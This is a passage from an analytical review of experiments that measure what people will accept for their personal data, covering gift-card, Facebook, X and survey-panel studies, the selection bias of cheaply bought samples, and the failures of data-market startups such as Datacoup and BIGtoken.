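Most of the purchase designs assume that sellers know the smallest payment they would accept. Experimenters have tried to measure this amount, the *willingness to accept*, for shopping records, personality scores, Facebook archives and posts on X. The answers range from a few cents to more than $10,000, partly because the researchers asked in different ways.

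### Getting an honest price

The easiest method is to ask people what they would charge for their data in an imaginary sale. Since they won't actually give up data or receive money, they can name $5,000 just to show disapproval. In a real sale, people who ask for too much miss out on the payment, and people who ask for too little give up data they would rather have kept.

Real sales have a different problem, which is that people bargain and may ask for more than their true minimum. Experimenters often avoid this by using a random-price method that the economists Becker, DeGroot and Marschak published in 1964. As with Roth and Schoenebeck's random offers, the seller names a minimum, a computer draws a price at random, and the seller sells at that price unless it is below the minimum.

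Suppose the lowest price Maya would accept for her data is $3. If she says $5 and the computer draws a price of $4, she misses a sale that would have left her $1 better off. If she says $1 and it draws $2, she has to sell at a loss of $1. She can avoid both mistakes only by saying $3.

Many people find this confusing and give a price they would like instead of the least they would accept. Some researchers therefore use a price list, where they ask for a yes or no to each of several prices. A computer then picks one price, and the answer to that price is binding. Others offer a single choice between two options, which is easier still but shows only whether someone's valuation is above or below one amount.

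These methods work only if people believe the sale could happen. For the same reason, very high answers are a poor measure of how much people value their data. Someone who is sure the computer will never draw a price as high as $5,000 can refuse to sell by asking for either $5,000 or $50,000.

### A $10 card or a $12 card

In *What is privacy worth?*, Acquisti, John and Loewenstein gave shoppers a single choice between two gift cards. Research assistants at a Pittsburgh shopping mall offered 349 women a card for answering a short survey. One card was worth $10 and anonymous. The other was worth $12, but the researchers recorded the shopper's name with the card number and could see which stores she used it in. Some women received one of the cards and could swap it for the other, while others chose between them.

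| Starting point | Ended up with the anonymous $10 card |
|---|---|
| Already had the $10 card | 52.1% |
| Had no card, read about the $10 card first | 42.2% |
| Had no card, read about the $12 card first | 26.7% |
| Already had the $12 card | 9.7% |

Shoppers in all four groups could end up with either card, so if each had a fixed valuation of privacy, about the same percentage of each group should have chosen the anonymous card. Instead, about half of the women who started with the anonymous card refused to trade it for $2 more, while only a tenth of those who started with the other card gave up $2 to get anonymity. The shoppers seemed to understand the offer, since nearly everyone in a further group chose the anonymous card when it was also the more valuable one.

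People generally want more money to give something up than they would pay to get it. For ordinary goods, the first amount is on average about 2.9 times the second. Acquisti and colleagues put the ratio for privacy at 5.47, but to calculate it they assumed that every shopper valued privacy at either $2 or nothing. Their ratio therefore only restates the two percentages and is only loosely comparable with the ratio for ordinary goods. The effect of reading about one card first is also less certain than the effect of already having it, because the researchers tested the two orders on different weekends.

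In a second experiment, 240 people in hospital cafeterias imagined similar choices. A third of those who imagined having the $12 card said they would give up $2 for privacy, over three times the share of shoppers who actually did. The two groups differed in other ways, so this isn't a clean test of hypothetical questions, but it suggests that people are more willing to give up imaginary money than real money to protect their privacy.

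In a hypothetical choice, 60 percent of people kept an anonymous card whether the payment for giving up their privacy was $2 or $4. When the researchers asked about other amounts, most answers were below 25 cents or above $11. Many people apparently either didn't mind giving up their privacy or didn't want to sell it, so a slightly better offer would have changed few minds.

In a survey by Winegar and Sunstein, the median American would pay $5 a month to keep personal data private but would charge $80 a month for access to it (cited in Nielsen 2021, *Measuring Lay Reactions to Personal Data Markets*).

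### Telling people what their data earn

In *Information Frictions and Heterogeneity in Valuations of Personal Data*, Collis, Moehring and colleagues (2022) offered to buy people's whole Facebook archives, including photographs and private messages, at a randomly drawn price. In the summer of 2021, 4,149 American Facebook users passed a test on how the offer worked and then named the lowest price they would accept. The median was $750. Many people asked for less than $250, but at least a quarter asked for $10,000 or more. The median was $1,000 for men and $558 for women, and $1,000 for White users and $500 for Black users.

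A buyer who wants an unbiased sample at a flat price would have to pay enough to satisfy even the quarter of people who ask the most, so the median asking price is of little use to that buyer.

The researchers then told some people that Facebook expected to earn about $400 from each North American user over the next three years, and told the others that Facebook had paid $400 to each affected user in a legal settlement over data. Everyone could then change their price. Of those who had asked for less than $400, 53 percent changed it, almost always upwards. People who had asked for more hardly changed theirs. In a separate check, the researchers invited 251 people to change their price without telling them anything new, and only six did.

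This information shouldn't matter to people who care only about their own loss of privacy. The computer draws a price regardless of what Facebook earns, so someone who would lose $100 worth of privacy should still ask for $100. Some participants may have realized that the loss could be larger than they had thought. Those who read about the settlement were more likely to cite the sensitivity of their data to explain their answer. Others may have thought it unfair to sell for $100 what earns somebody else $400, or may have started bargaining despite the rules.

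Some people probably copied the $400 figure, since the share asking for exactly that amount rose from 0.9 to 7.3 percent. Collis and colleagues reply that if the figure had simply pulled answers towards it, high prices would have come down as well. But people who asked for $10,000 because they didn't want to sell had no reason to lower their price.

Neither $400 figure is a market price for the archive, because Facebook's revenue per user also has to cover the cost of running the service, and a settlement compensates people for an alleged wrong. Still, the information reduced the share of people willing to sell at just under $400 from 39 to 30 percent.

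The random draws produced only 18 sellers, and 14 of them uploaded their data. The other four turned down more money than they had said they would accept, perhaps because they had second thoughts or found downloading the archive a nuisance.

### When the buyer can make money from the data

In a follow-up with 500 people, Collis and colleagues described the use of the Facebook data as either research or commercial, and found no significant difference in the prices people asked. An experiment at Cornell University, described in *Secondary Market Monetization and Willingness to Share Personal Data*, suggests that people do mind commercial use if the offer states it explicitly.

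In one experiment, 1,188 participants, mostly students, took a 50-question personality test. They then decided, at each of five prices from one cent to $2.99, whether to sell their scores, with their identity attached, to strangers in the same subject pool. Each participant considered four versions of the offer in random order. The experimenter picked one version at random and carried out the participant's decision, so data was actually sold.

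| Who would receive the scores | Refused every price |
|---|---|
| One person | 21% |
| Thirty people | 29% |
| One person who could profit from them | 37% |
| One person who could sell them to a third party | About 40% |

The possibility of resale also raised the remaining sellers' asking price by 39 cents, compared with 10 cents for having 30 recipients. People apparently minded one stranger making money from their scores more than 30 strangers seeing them. The experimenter suggests that they may have felt the scores still belonged to them, or thought it unfair that somebody else would profit.

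The random-price rule gave participants no reason to hold out for a share of that profit. They may still have done so if they misunderstood the rule, and the experimenter acknowledges that such rules can be confusing.

Much of the effect of possible resale came from seeing several offers. Across all four decisions, the possibility of resale made the odds of refusing 2.8 times as high. In people's first decisions, before they had anything to compare, the odds were only about 1.6 times as high, and the prices people asked hardly differed with or without resale. A driver who sees one set of terms for one car is in a situation more like the first decision.

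### Selling an X archive for a dollar

People seemed to want far less for their X (formerly Twitter) data than for their Facebook data. Alizadeh and Gilardi ran two online experiments, each with 1,250 American users of X, for *Data marketplaces can increase the willingness to share social media data* (2025). In the first, they promised to remove sensitive information before any sale. Some participants considered donating their archive to researchers, others selling it to a single research buyer, and others using a marketplace with at least 25 buyers. The suggested prices ranged from 25 cents to $1 for some participants and from $1 to $1.75 for others.

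About two thirds of the participants were willing to share their data. Offering money raised the share by 12 to 25 percentage points compared with asking people to donate their data, and the share was 6.8 points higher with the marketplace than with the single buyer. In the marketplace, nearly 64 percent named a minimum price within the suggested range.

Alizadeh and Gilardi contrast these prices with the $5 to $10 that earlier studies had offered for such data. But the marketplace prices are per buyer. Since a sale needed at least 25 buyers, someone who asked for 50 cents would receive at least $12.50. Each buyer pays little because many buyers can use the same data and share the cost, so a low price per buyer doesn't show that people value their privacy less.

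The participants may not have done this arithmetic, though. Those with a single buyer asked for about as little as those with 25. Raising the suggested range didn't significantly change the minimum prices either.

The second experiment compared university researchers with small and medium-sized companies as buyers. People were 5.5 points more willing to sell to researchers, a difference that could be due to chance. A tool that removed sensitive data before the archive left the seller's computer had no clear effect.

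In both experiments, participants named their prices under random-price rules and learned afterwards that the researchers wouldn't collect any data. They may have believed the sale was real when they answered, but none of them had to download an archive and send it to a stranger, the stage at which four of the 18 Facebook sellers dropped out.

### Choosing not to look

People may also sell their data cheaply because they prefer not to know what they are giving up. In *Privacy and Information Avoidance*, Svirsky (2022) offered online participants money to share their Facebook profile with the person running the survey. When the screen showed the choice plainly, 67 percent refused to share it for 50 cents, according to an earlier version of the paper, *Why Are Privacy Preferences Inconsistent?* (2018).

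Other participants saw a version of the choice that hid the privacy terms. As Svirsky describes it, they could take 2 cents with "Privacy Option A" or 52 cents with "Privacy Option B", and could first reveal what the options meant. When they could avoid looking, people became willing to give away their data for small bonuses, even though people in the same experiment would pay nearly an hour's wages for privacy. This didn't happen when the hidden item was a second sum of money, so a dislike of clicking doesn't explain it.

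Svirsky first ran the experiment a few weeks before the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a political consulting firm turned out to have collected data on millions of Facebook users. Svirsky repeated it at the height of the scandal and again a month later. People valued privacy about as much as before, but they were less inclined to avoid information about the privacy terms. A market-maker that puts its privacy terms behind a link may therefore find many sellers who accept low prices, then lose some of them when data misuse is in the news.

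### Refusing to name a price

Some people may object to buying and selling personal data at all. In Nielsen's experiment, 295 Americans read about a man who runs a messaging website and has an offer from a data broker for his users' data. Participants could suggest a price per data point, from a tenth of a cent to $1,000, or say that the sale shouldn't take place. More than 40 percent rejected the sale, whether the site was for college alumni or for people trading car parts.

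Not knowing the usual price doesn't explain these refusals. Nielsen let some participants click to see that such data usually sell for about a cent per user. Most of them looked, and 40 percent of those who did still refused to name a price. When Nielsen then asked what share of the money John should pass on to his users, participants refused just as often. In an earlier experiment that Nielsen used as a model, everyone was willing to price a pen that a student had bought from a colleague.

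Nielsen concludes that many people don't accept market rules for personal data, and doubts that sharing the revenue would be enough to change this. But John is selling other people's data, and giving them a share of the proceeds doesn't give them a right to refuse. Someone who thinks only users have the right to sell their data could reject John's deal and still sell their own. The experiment is therefore better evidence against the trade GM and its brokers conducted than against a market in which drivers sell their own data.

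In *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots*, Tran, Lu and colleagues (2025) asked 300 American ChatGPT users how willing they would be to give chatbots access to four kinds of their data, first in return for more personalized answers and then for a premium subscription worth $200 a month. Both offers were hypothetical, and users answered on a scale from 0 (strongly disagree) to 100 (strongly agree), with 50 as neutral.

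| Data | For personalized answers | For a $200-a-month subscription |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot history | 62.9 | 61.1 |
| Search history | 34.9 | 36.8 |
| Access to their device | 21.4 | 26.7 |
| Email | 16.6 | 24.7 |

According to the abstract, people "uniformly rejected" sharing email, search history and device access. On average, they were willing to share their chatbot history, even though they rated these conversations as more sensitive than the contents of emails. One likely reason is that the chatbot company already has the conversations, so people felt they had less to lose. The shoppers who started with the identified card were in a similar position.

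The subscription made little difference to any of the answers, but it was probably worth much less than $200 to most of these people. Nearly three quarters used a free account, and only about 2 percent had ChatGPT's top plan. Offering $200 in cash might have had quite a different result.

### Is there a privacy paradox?

The *privacy paradox* is the apparent contradiction between people's strong concern for privacy and their readiness to give data away for very little. In a well-known example, the economists Athey, Catalini and Tucker offered students a free pizza for the email addresses of their closest friends. Many accepted, according to socialscience.international's *Why Do We Share Our Personal Data?*

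The gift card experiment casts doubt on the explanation that people's actions reveal what they really want, and so they must not care very much about privacy. The same $2 choice would make shoppers look careless or protective, depending on which card they received first. Most people start out online with their data already exposed, like the shoppers with the $12 card, so their reluctance to pay for privacy tools is little evidence of what they would charge for data they thought were private. Another weakness is that the students in the pizza experiment were giving away their friends' privacy as well as their own. More generally, a price can be low because other people's data have already revealed most of what a seller could hide.

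The law professor Daniel Solove called the privacy paradox a myth in 2021, arguing that its proponents confuse general attitudes with particular decisions. A person can think privacy is very important and still see no harm in telling one shop their address.

Cofone (2026), in *The Privacy Paradox Is a Misnomer*, also rejects the term "privacy paradox". Cofone argues that people are responding reasonably to uncertainty, because they can't know who will get their data or what will happen as a result. Many researchers instead blame temptation, in which people give in to an immediate reward and neglect a later harm.

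To separate the two explanations, Cofone offered 357 people a $7 Starbucks voucher if they let a promotional website publish their name and favorite drink, or a $5 voucher if they didn't. They could decide immediately or wait a week for more details about the website. The vouchers would arrive at the same time either way. Waiting reduced the value of both vouchers by $1 for one group, while deciding immediately did so for another.

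| | Chose privacy immediately | Chose disclosure immediately | Waited |
|---|---|---|---|
| No charge | 25% | 53% | 22% |
| Waiting cost $1 | 20% | 65% | 14% |
| Deciding immediately cost $1 | 10% | 29% | 61% |

People who know they are easily tempted should be willing to pay to commit to privacy in advance, while people who are uncertain should be willing to pay to wait for information. Only 12 people paid to commit early and 17 paid to wait, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

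Cofone relies more on the large increase in waiting when an immediate decision cost $1, but an extra dollar is a good reason to wait even for people with no interest in the details. The figures do suggest that few people wanted to commit themselves, which counts against one version of the temptation explanation. They can't rule out temptation among people who are unaware of it, since those people wouldn't pay for protection against it.

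Neither explanation accounts for the 35 people who disclosed their data immediately for $6. By waiting, they could have had $7 for the same disclosure, at the same time. They probably wanted to get the decision over with. Convenience seems to have mattered to more people than either motive the experiment was meant to test.

Cofone's general argument doesn't depend on the vouchers, though. Caring about privacy and disclosing personal data for little money contradict each other only if people have a fixed price for their data and know what they are selling. The evidence is against both conditions, and so against the paradox.

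Cofone wants clearer information about how companies use data, and a right for people to have their data removed if they change their minds. Svirsky's results suggest that information alone won't be enough, because some people will avoid it even when it is free and takes one click. A right to withdraw would still help those who learn about a risk later.

### Why the prices don't add up to a market price

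These experiments are most reliable when they compare similar people who receive different offers. They give good reason to expect that sellers will ask for more when their data starts out private, and that some will drop out when they learn the data will be resold. They also show that people differ enormously in how much they ask.

The amounts are much less reliable. People asked a median of $750 for a Facebook archive but typically under $2 for an X archive. The Facebook archive included private messages, and the X price was per buyer, but nobody knows how much of the gap these differences explain. Estimates for single facts are lower still on average. Lin (2021) estimated that people value privacy for its own sake, apart from any financial loss, at 14 cents to $2.37 per demographic detail.

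Researchers also can't distinguish someone who would sell for $4 from someone who would never sell if their price list stops at $2.99. A market price depends on buyers as well as sellers, but in these experiments researchers or a computer set the payments, and no buyer had to decide whether the data were worth the money. Before Collis and colleagues told people about the $400, about 60 percent of them wanted at least that much for their Facebook archive. Most would have refused a buyer's offer of three years of Facebook's expected revenue per user.

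## Experiments on who sells and how skewed the data become

To measure how skewed a sample becomes when a buyer pays only the lower asking prices, a researcher needs some information about the people who don't sell.

### An auction of body weights

Huberman, Adar and Fine (2005), in *Valuating privacy*, asked people how much they would want to be paid to reveal a personal fact, such as their weight or age. They used a sealed reverse auction, in which the person who named the lowest price had to reveal the fact to the other participants and was paid the second-lowest price.

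People asked for more money the less desirable they thought their own trait was, and the relationship was roughly linear. Those who differed slightly from the group in a flattering way, such as weighing a little less, asked for less.

Suppose five people weigh 130, 145, 160, 190 and 225 pounds and want $5, $10, $20, $60 and $150 to reveal their weights. Their average weight is 170 pounds. A buyer who pays up to $20 gets data from only the three lightest people, whose average is 145. Tripling the top price to $60 adds one person and raises the estimate only to 156. Aperjis and Huberman later designed their choice between a gamble and a certain payment for this kind of problem.

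In *Putting a Price Tag on Personal Information*, a review of 37 publications, Wagner, Wessels and colleagues report that people in the auction asked an average of $74.06 to reveal their weight. In *When 25 Cents is too much*, Grossklags and Acquisti (2007) offered 47 participants at Carnegie Mellon University, mostly students, $1 or 25 cents to have their weight or quiz score read out. The participants almost always accepted. When asked hypothetically, they gave an average price of $31.80 for their weight. Wagner and colleagues attribute the difference between the $74.06 and $31.80 averages to the different ways of asking.

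The participants' weights may also have affected the results. The men averaged 152 pounds and the women 124, compared with national averages of almost 191 and 163. If people mainly charge for facts that make them look bad, most of this group had little reason to charge for revealing their weight.

Revealing personal data to fellow participants also differs from revealing it to a company, because people might feel embarrassed in front of other participants, whereas an insurer's customers might worry about their premiums.

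### A taste for privacy and the fear of a worse deal

Lin (2021), in *Valuing Intrinsic and Instrumental Preferences for Privacy*, separated these two motives. Some people dislike revealing a fact whatever happens next, which Lin calls an intrinsic preference. Others expect a worse deal once a company knows the fact, which Lin calls an instrumental preference. Someone sells if

payment > taste for privacy + expected loss from a worse deal

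The expected loss is negative for people who would get a better deal. Suppose a company offers $1 for people's incomes and then treats richer customers 30 cents better than those who refuse, and poorer customers 30 cents worse. These invented cases show how the sample can tilt either way:

| | Taste for privacy | Expected loss | Lowest payment | Sells for $1? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal tastes: richer person | 80 cents | −30 cents | 50 cents | Yes |
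| Equal tastes: poorer person | 80 cents | 30 cents | $1.10 | No |
| Unequal tastes: richer person | $1.50 | −30 cents | $1.20 | No |
| Unequal tastes: poorer person | 20 cents | 30 cents | 50 cents | Yes |

A company that treated every refusal as a sign of low income would be right in the first pair and wrong in the second.

To see which happens, Lin first had people fill in a survey about smartwatches, their plans to buy digital devices, and personal details such as age, income and children. They could decline to answer any personal question. After they had finished and could no longer change their answers, a new screen asked whether they would share each one with a smartwatch manufacturer. Lin could therefore compare the answers people agreed to share with those they withheld. A commercial buyer usually can't make this comparison, because it doesn't have the data that people declined to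 sell.

Some participants received nothing for sharing. For others, each answer they shared raised their chance of winning a gift card by one percentage point, which was worth about 33 cents on average. For a further group, the reward also depended on the answers themselves. The manufacturer was supposedly looking for people with high incomes who planned to buy a digital device, so such people would get more and others less.

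The table shows how many people shared some of these details when the reward didn't depend on their answers:

| Detail | No payment | About 33 cents |
|---|---|---|
| Gender | 50% | 70% |
| Age | 47% | 68% |
| Race | 42% | 63% |
| Income | 36% | 56% |
| Children | 29% | 53% |
| Purchase plans | 43% | 54% |

The average taste for privacy was only 14 cents to $2.37 per detail, but someone at the 95th percentile wanted $2.19 to $5.08, and a company might have to pay as much as $29.72 per person for a representative set of demographic profiles. These higher figures depend heavily on Lin's statistical model because the actual offers were much smaller. Lin also found that the most reluctant people often wanted more than their data would be worth to a firm.

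Richer and better-educated people had a stronger taste for privacy. This outweighed the reward for having a high income, so richer people were more likely to keep their income private. For purchase plans, the fear of a worse deal mattered more, so people who didn't intend to buy were more likely to hide that. A manufacturer that relied on the shared answers would therefore think its potential customers were poorer and keener to buy than they were.

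In Lin's simulations of personalized pricing, treating a refusal to share data as information about the person removed the bias in the predictions. It improved the pricing only slightly, because the people who refused differed too much from one another.

The two motives are also harder to separate outside this experiment. Lin invented the manufacturer, so participants had never dealt with it. Customers of a real company already have expectations about how it will use their data, and a refusal may reflect those expectations as well as a taste for privacy.

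Lin's follow-up survey offers some support for Aperjis and Huberman's market. In it, 65 percent of participants said they would prefer a certain reward to the lottery when both had the same average value. But the question was yes-or-no, so the answers don't show how large a discount a buyer could get by offering certainty.

### How an offer changes who accepts it

The way a buyer presents its offer, called choice architecture, also influences who sells. Lin and Strulov-Shlain tested this in *Choice Architecture, Privacy Valuations, and Selection Bias in Consumer Data* (2024) with 5,028 American Facebook users. Participants put a price on five kinds of data: their profile page, posts, likes, list of friends and followers, and answers to the survey itself. They said yes or no to a list of prices and then typed the exact minimum they would accept. Each had a 2 percent chance that one of their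 answers would count, with a computer drawing the price at random between $0 and $95.

The researchers randomly varied the preselected answer and the range of listed prices. In the opt-out version, "yes" was already selected beside every price, so people had to act to refuse. In the opt-in version, "no" was already selected, and in a third version neither was. The listed prices ran either from $0 to $50 or from $50 to $100. Everyone could type any amount, and the researchers explained that the list had no effect on the price the computer would draw. People who knew the lowest price they would accept should have given the same answer in every version.

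The opt-out version lowered valuations by about 20 percent compared with opt-in, and the lower price range lowered them by about 31 percent compared with the higher one. The published article gives 22 and 37 percent because the researchers read the coefficients of a logarithmic model directly as percentages. In dollars, the effects were about $5 and $16, counting every answer above $100 as $100.

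Still, people's prices depended on the data being sold. They wanted more for a longer history of posts and likes than for a shorter one, and more for their list of friends than for their survey answers, even when the researchers looked only at the first item each person priced.

The people who asked for less were on average younger, poorer, less educated and more likely to click on Facebook advertisements. The same groups also responded more strongly to the presentation. Suppose a buyer offers $40 to 100 richer and 100 poorer people, and 40 of the richer and 50 of the poorer accept. If ten more of the richer people and 25 more of the poorer ones accept when shown a lower price list, the buyer gets 125 records instead of 90, but the richer group's share falls from 44 to 40 percent.

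Most of this effect came from the price range, which had a clearly stronger influence on people with low valuations (a correlation of −0.46). The default's influence was almost unrelated to people's valuations (−0.04). A pre-selected "yes" may therefore bring in more data without changing the mix of sellers much, while a low price list mainly attracts more people who would have sold cheaply anyway.

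Companies usually judge their offers by how many people accept. OneTrust, which supplies consent banners to websites, promotes the consent rate as the main measure of a banner's success. A company that looks only at this rate won't notice if a banner that raises it also makes the data less representative.

### Giving up some data for less bias

Lin and Strulov-Shlain calculated who would have sold at each price from $25 to $90 under each presentation. They then compared the presentation that brought in the most data with the one that produced the least bias, meaning the smallest difference between sellers and all participants in characteristics such as age, income and education.

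In an earlier draft, Lin and Strulov-Shlain (2023) reported that switching to the least biased presentation reduced bias by an average of 46.5 percent and the amount of data by 7.7 percent. If a company could show different groups different presentations, it could reduce bias by 71.4 percent while collecting 9.0 percent less data. The 2024 version instead reports a median ratio, with bias falling by 4.76 percent for every 1 percent reduction in data.

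Whether the switch is worthwhile depends on R, the value to the company of 1 percent more data divided by the value of 1 percent less bias. With the 2024 medians, the company should switch if

R × (1 − 0.78) − 1.38 < 4.76, so R < 28

In the formula, 0.78 is the percentage increase in data from paying 1 percent more, and 1.38 is the percentage reduction in bias. Both are included because a company that buys fewer records also saves their price, which in the model reflects what a higher payment would have achieved. By this estimate, a company should keep the presentation that maximizes volume only if it values a 1 percent increase in data at least 28 times as much as a 1 percent reduction in bias.

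The percentages can make this decision look easier than it is. Halving a small bias may make little practical difference. Choosing the least biased of six presentations after seeing the results can also make the gain look larger than it would be with new participants, because the presentations differ partly by chance.

The choice of presentation matters most when the buyer pays little and gets a small sample. As the price rises, both presentations bring in more of the same people, and the difference between them shrinks.

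### People who refuse at any price

About a fifth of the participants valued their data at more than $100, and 18.3 percent of all responses were "I do not want to share my data at any price". Such refusals made up 7 percent of responses for survey answers and 31.7 percent for the list of friends and followers, perhaps partly because that list also describes other people. Only 3.7 percent of participants would sell none of the five items, so most refusals came from people who would sell at least one other item.

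People also refused outright more often when they saw the lower price range (21.2 percent of answers) than when they saw the higher one (15.5 percent). Lin and Strulov-Shlain suggest that low prices may have annoyed some people. Others may have found it easier to refuse than to work out a figure far above the listed prices. The computer never offered more than $95, so the experiment didn't test whether people who answered "not at any price" would also refuse a much larger sum, such as $10,000.

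For a buyer with an ordinary budget, it makes little difference whether people who refuse $100 want $500 or would never sell. Buying 200 records at a flat $100 each would cost $20,000, and the sample would still leave out about a fifth of the population. If 25 percent of the people willing to sell had an illness, the true rate could be anywhere from 20 percent, if none of the refusers had it, to 40 percent, if all of them did.

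People who refuse to sell at any price are a serious problem for the purchase designs. Aperjis and Huberman's market needs a payment that nearly everyone will accept, and the designs that buy expensive records less often need some chance of buying each one. If a record is never for sale, that chance is zero, and no weighting of the purchased records can make up for its absence. Asking for less sensitive data would help more than changing the auction, since far fewer people refused to sell their survey answers than their list of friends.

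### Repairing a skewed sample

A buyer who knows the makeup of the population can give more weight to sellers from underrepresented groups. Suppose half of the population has a high income but only 50 of 200 sellers do. Counting each of those 50 twice, and each of the other 150 as two thirds of a person, restores the balance. The result is about as precise as one from 150 balanced records. If only 20 of the sellers had high incomes, each would count five times, and the result would be about as precise as one from 72 balanced records.

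Matching the sample to the population's income works if richer people who sell their data resemble richer people who refuse. In the weight auction, the price people asked depended on their weight, which was the information being sold. If heavier people in every income group are less willing to sell, the estimate of average weight will be too low even when the sample matches the population's income perfectly. The reductions in bias that Lin and Strulov-Shlain report have the same limitation, because they are based on differences in background characteristics and not in whatever a buyer might want to learn from the Facebook data.

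Another option is to buy fewer profiles at a higher price. Lin's figures suggest that $3,000 would buy about 100 representative profiles at $30 each, or 1,000 profiles at $3 each from the people most willing to sell. If a quarter of the population has some trait, chance would typically throw off an estimate of that share by 4.3 percentage points with 100 profiles and 1.4 points with 1,000. The smaller sample is therefore better if the trait's share among the cheaper sellers differs from its share in the population by more than about 4 points. With $30,000, that threshold falls to about 1.3 points, so a larger budget strengthens the case for paying more per person.

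Large skewed samples can easily be further off than that. Bradley and colleagues, cited by Lin and Strulov-Shlain, found that large but unrepresentative surveys overestimated the COVID-19 vaccination rate by 14 to 17 percentage points compared with a small representative survey.

A small sample is less useful to a company that wants to target individuals. A few hundred records may be enough to learn how income affects demand for smartwatches, but they don't show what a particular customer earns. Even for general questions, a high price doesn't guarantee a representative sample. The $30 estimate is for ordinary demographic details. A buyer of Facebook data would have to offer far more, and some people would still refuse.

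Changing the presentation is the fix that loses the least data, perhaps only a few percent. But showing different groups different offers encourages some people to sell and discourages others. A company could justify that on statistical grounds and still be manipulating people. The low price list raises a similar concern, because it lets the buyer pay less and most strongly affects people who are younger, poorer and less educated. A market meant to compensate people would have reason to avoid that list even if it produced unbiased data.

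### What American panels can show

Both experiments used American adults who had agreed to take part in an online study, so they missed people who avoid such studies. Lin recruited from a commercial survey panel and thinks the estimated tastes for privacy are too low if panel members share data more readily than other people. Lin and Strulov-Shlain recruited some participants through Facebook advertisements to widen the range, but they excluded anyone over 64. They note earlier evidence that older people value privacy more, so their experiment may understate how many people would refuse.

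The samples were unrepresentative in different ways. In Lin's experiment, 14 percent of participants had household incomes of $100,000 or more, compared with 29 percent of the population. In Lin and Strulov-Shlain's, 64 percent had at least a bachelor's degree, compared with 33 percent of the population. Richer and better-educated people were still more reluctant to sell in both experiments, which is fairly good evidence that data bought cheaply from American internet users will underrepresent them.

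The evidence on gender and race is less consistent. In Lin and Strulov-Shlain's experiment, women valued their Facebook data more than men did, but in Collis and colleagues' experiment, the median woman asked for much less than the median man. White participants were more willing to share than minority participants in Lin's experiment, whereas Collis and colleagues found that the median White user wanted twice as much as the median Black user. Wagner and colleagues report that most of the studies they reviewed found no significant differences by age, gender or income, although studies as small as Grossklags and Acquisti's could easily have missed real differences.

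Lin and Strulov-Shlain describe their experiment as a proof of concept and warn that the pattern of valuations may differ in other settings. Someone buying medical records, or data in another country, would need to test who refuses to sell in that setting. The direction of the bias can depend on the question even among the same people, as it did for income and purchase plans in Lin's experiment.

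## What operating data markets have paid

The experimenters could pay people whatever their research budgets allowed, but a company that pays for data has to find a buyer who will cover the payments. What people can earn therefore depends on how much buyers will pay for their data.

### How much there is to share

Heidhues and colleagues put the combined 2024 profit of Google and Meta at €149 billion. They guess that 20 to 30 percent of it, or €30–45 billion, came from Europe. Divided among the EU's roughly 450 million residents, that would be about €65–100 each a year, or €5–8 a month.

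Actual payments could be much lower. Some of both companies' profit doesn't depend on a record of anyone's behavior. Google, for example, sells cloud computing, and it can match an advertisement to the words somebody has just typed into a search box. Some of the European profit comes from countries outside the EU, and neither company would pay users all of its profit. One user couldn't rely on even a correct average to decide what to ask for, because losing one person's data costs a platform almost nothing.

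The total could also be higher, since retailers, data brokers and AI developers earn money from personal data too. Heidhues and colleagues note that data for targeted advertising lose value quickly, so platforms keep collecting more. A platform that had to pay for such data would therefore have to keep paying.

In 2012, MIT Technology Review predicted that the question of who gets this money would ruin Facebook. It reasoned that Facebook could justify its share price only by raising its profit per user at an unlikely rate. Facebook would keep less of that profit if it shared it with users, but if it refused, a rival could attract them by paying them.

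The unlikely growth happened. Facebook's annual revenue was less than $4 billion when the magazine made its forecast, and Meta now accounts for a large part of the €149 billion. A rival also had much less to offer than the forecast implied. Facebook then earned about $4 a year from each user, so a similar network that gave away half its revenue would have paid each user about $2 a year. It would also have needed many users before it had any advertising revenue to share.

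### Companies that paid for existing data

Entrepreneurs had been trying to build data markets outside social networks since the mid-2000s. One of the first, Seth Goldstein, offered Root Vault, a browser extension that recorded what people looked at so they could sell the record. Root Vault's main customers were mortgage brokers looking for borrowers, according to Money's *Forget Facebook, Meet The Company That Will Pay You*. Goldstein never attracted enough users, the housing crisis destroyed the brokers' businesses, and Root Vault shut down.

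In early 2014 a New York company called Datacoup offered people $8 a month for access to their social media accounts and card transactions. It had 1,500 testers but no buyer for the data, according to The Register (2014). Sustainable Brands' *Datacoup Lets Users Unlock the Value of Their Personal Data for Cash* reports just over 1,200 active testers at the public launch and more than 10,000 people on a waiting list. By then the maximum payment was $10 a month. Money reported that Datacoup still had no buyers and was paying people from its own funds.

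Datacoup's offer of up to $10 a month shows how much the company was willing to spend to attract sellers, but not what anyone would pay for their data. The top rate comes to $120 a year, more than even the higher estimate of what Google and Meta together earned per EU resident in 2024. If all 10,000 people on the waiting list had joined at that rate, Datacoup would have owed them $1.2 million a year. Oded Netzer, a professor at Columbia Business School, told Money that businesses might already have all the information they needed.

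Datacoup remained the standard example for some years. *Paying for Privacy and the Personal Data Economy* (Elvy, 2017) used it to illustrate companies that buy data directly from individuals. Datacoup bought the assets of a contemporary, Enliken, in 2014, according to the investment firm Bee Partners. Enliken let websites accept visitors' data in place of a payment or a registration form.

Two other companies, Personal and digi.me, offered people a place to gather their own records. By the time they merged, they had raised more than $45 million between them, according to digi.me (2017). That figure is money from investors and doesn't show whether users earned anything.

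BIGtoken claimed far more users than any of these. It asked people to answer questions, take surveys and connect their online accounts, then sold the anonymized data to advertisers. Its founding company, SRAX, planned to give users tokens for signing up, for filling in data and for each sale. Users would be able to exchange the tokens for a share of a pool containing part of the revenue, according to MarTech's *SRAX readies its BIG platform so users can make money*. SRAX would keep the rest of the revenue, and declined to say how much a user could earn.

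BIGtoken later advertised more than 16 million members in PR Newswire's *Censorship and Data*. Its chief revenue officer told Communications of the ACM, "Our users are averaging about $15 a week." Paying all 16 million members that much would have cost about $12.5 billion a year. But the magazine reported that each of the largest companies paying consumers for data had revenue of less than $10 million a year. With $10 million, BIGtoken could have paid $15 a week to about 13,000 people, or 63 cents a year to every member. The $15 average may have covered only a small group of active users.

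BIGtoken disclosed that its auditor had resigned in April 2022, and in 2023 the SEC, the US securities regulator, revoked the registration of its securities.

A competitor called Killi rewarded people for data about their profile, shopping, browsing and device with points they could exchange for gift cards or cryptocurrency. Sagar Shah of the AI firm Fractal estimated that most people could make $100 to $300 a year from such services. Even at $100 each, paying 100,000 people would use up all the revenue of a company that took in $10 million a year.

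An average also hides large differences between sellers. Communications of the ACM gave the example that advertisers value the browsing record of somebody about to buy a Tesla or a Ferrari more than that of somebody looking for a used Chrysler minivan. A market that pays what advertisers think each record is worth may therefore pay the most to people who need the money least. People from groups that advertisers have little data on can also get more for their data.

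### A market with published accounts

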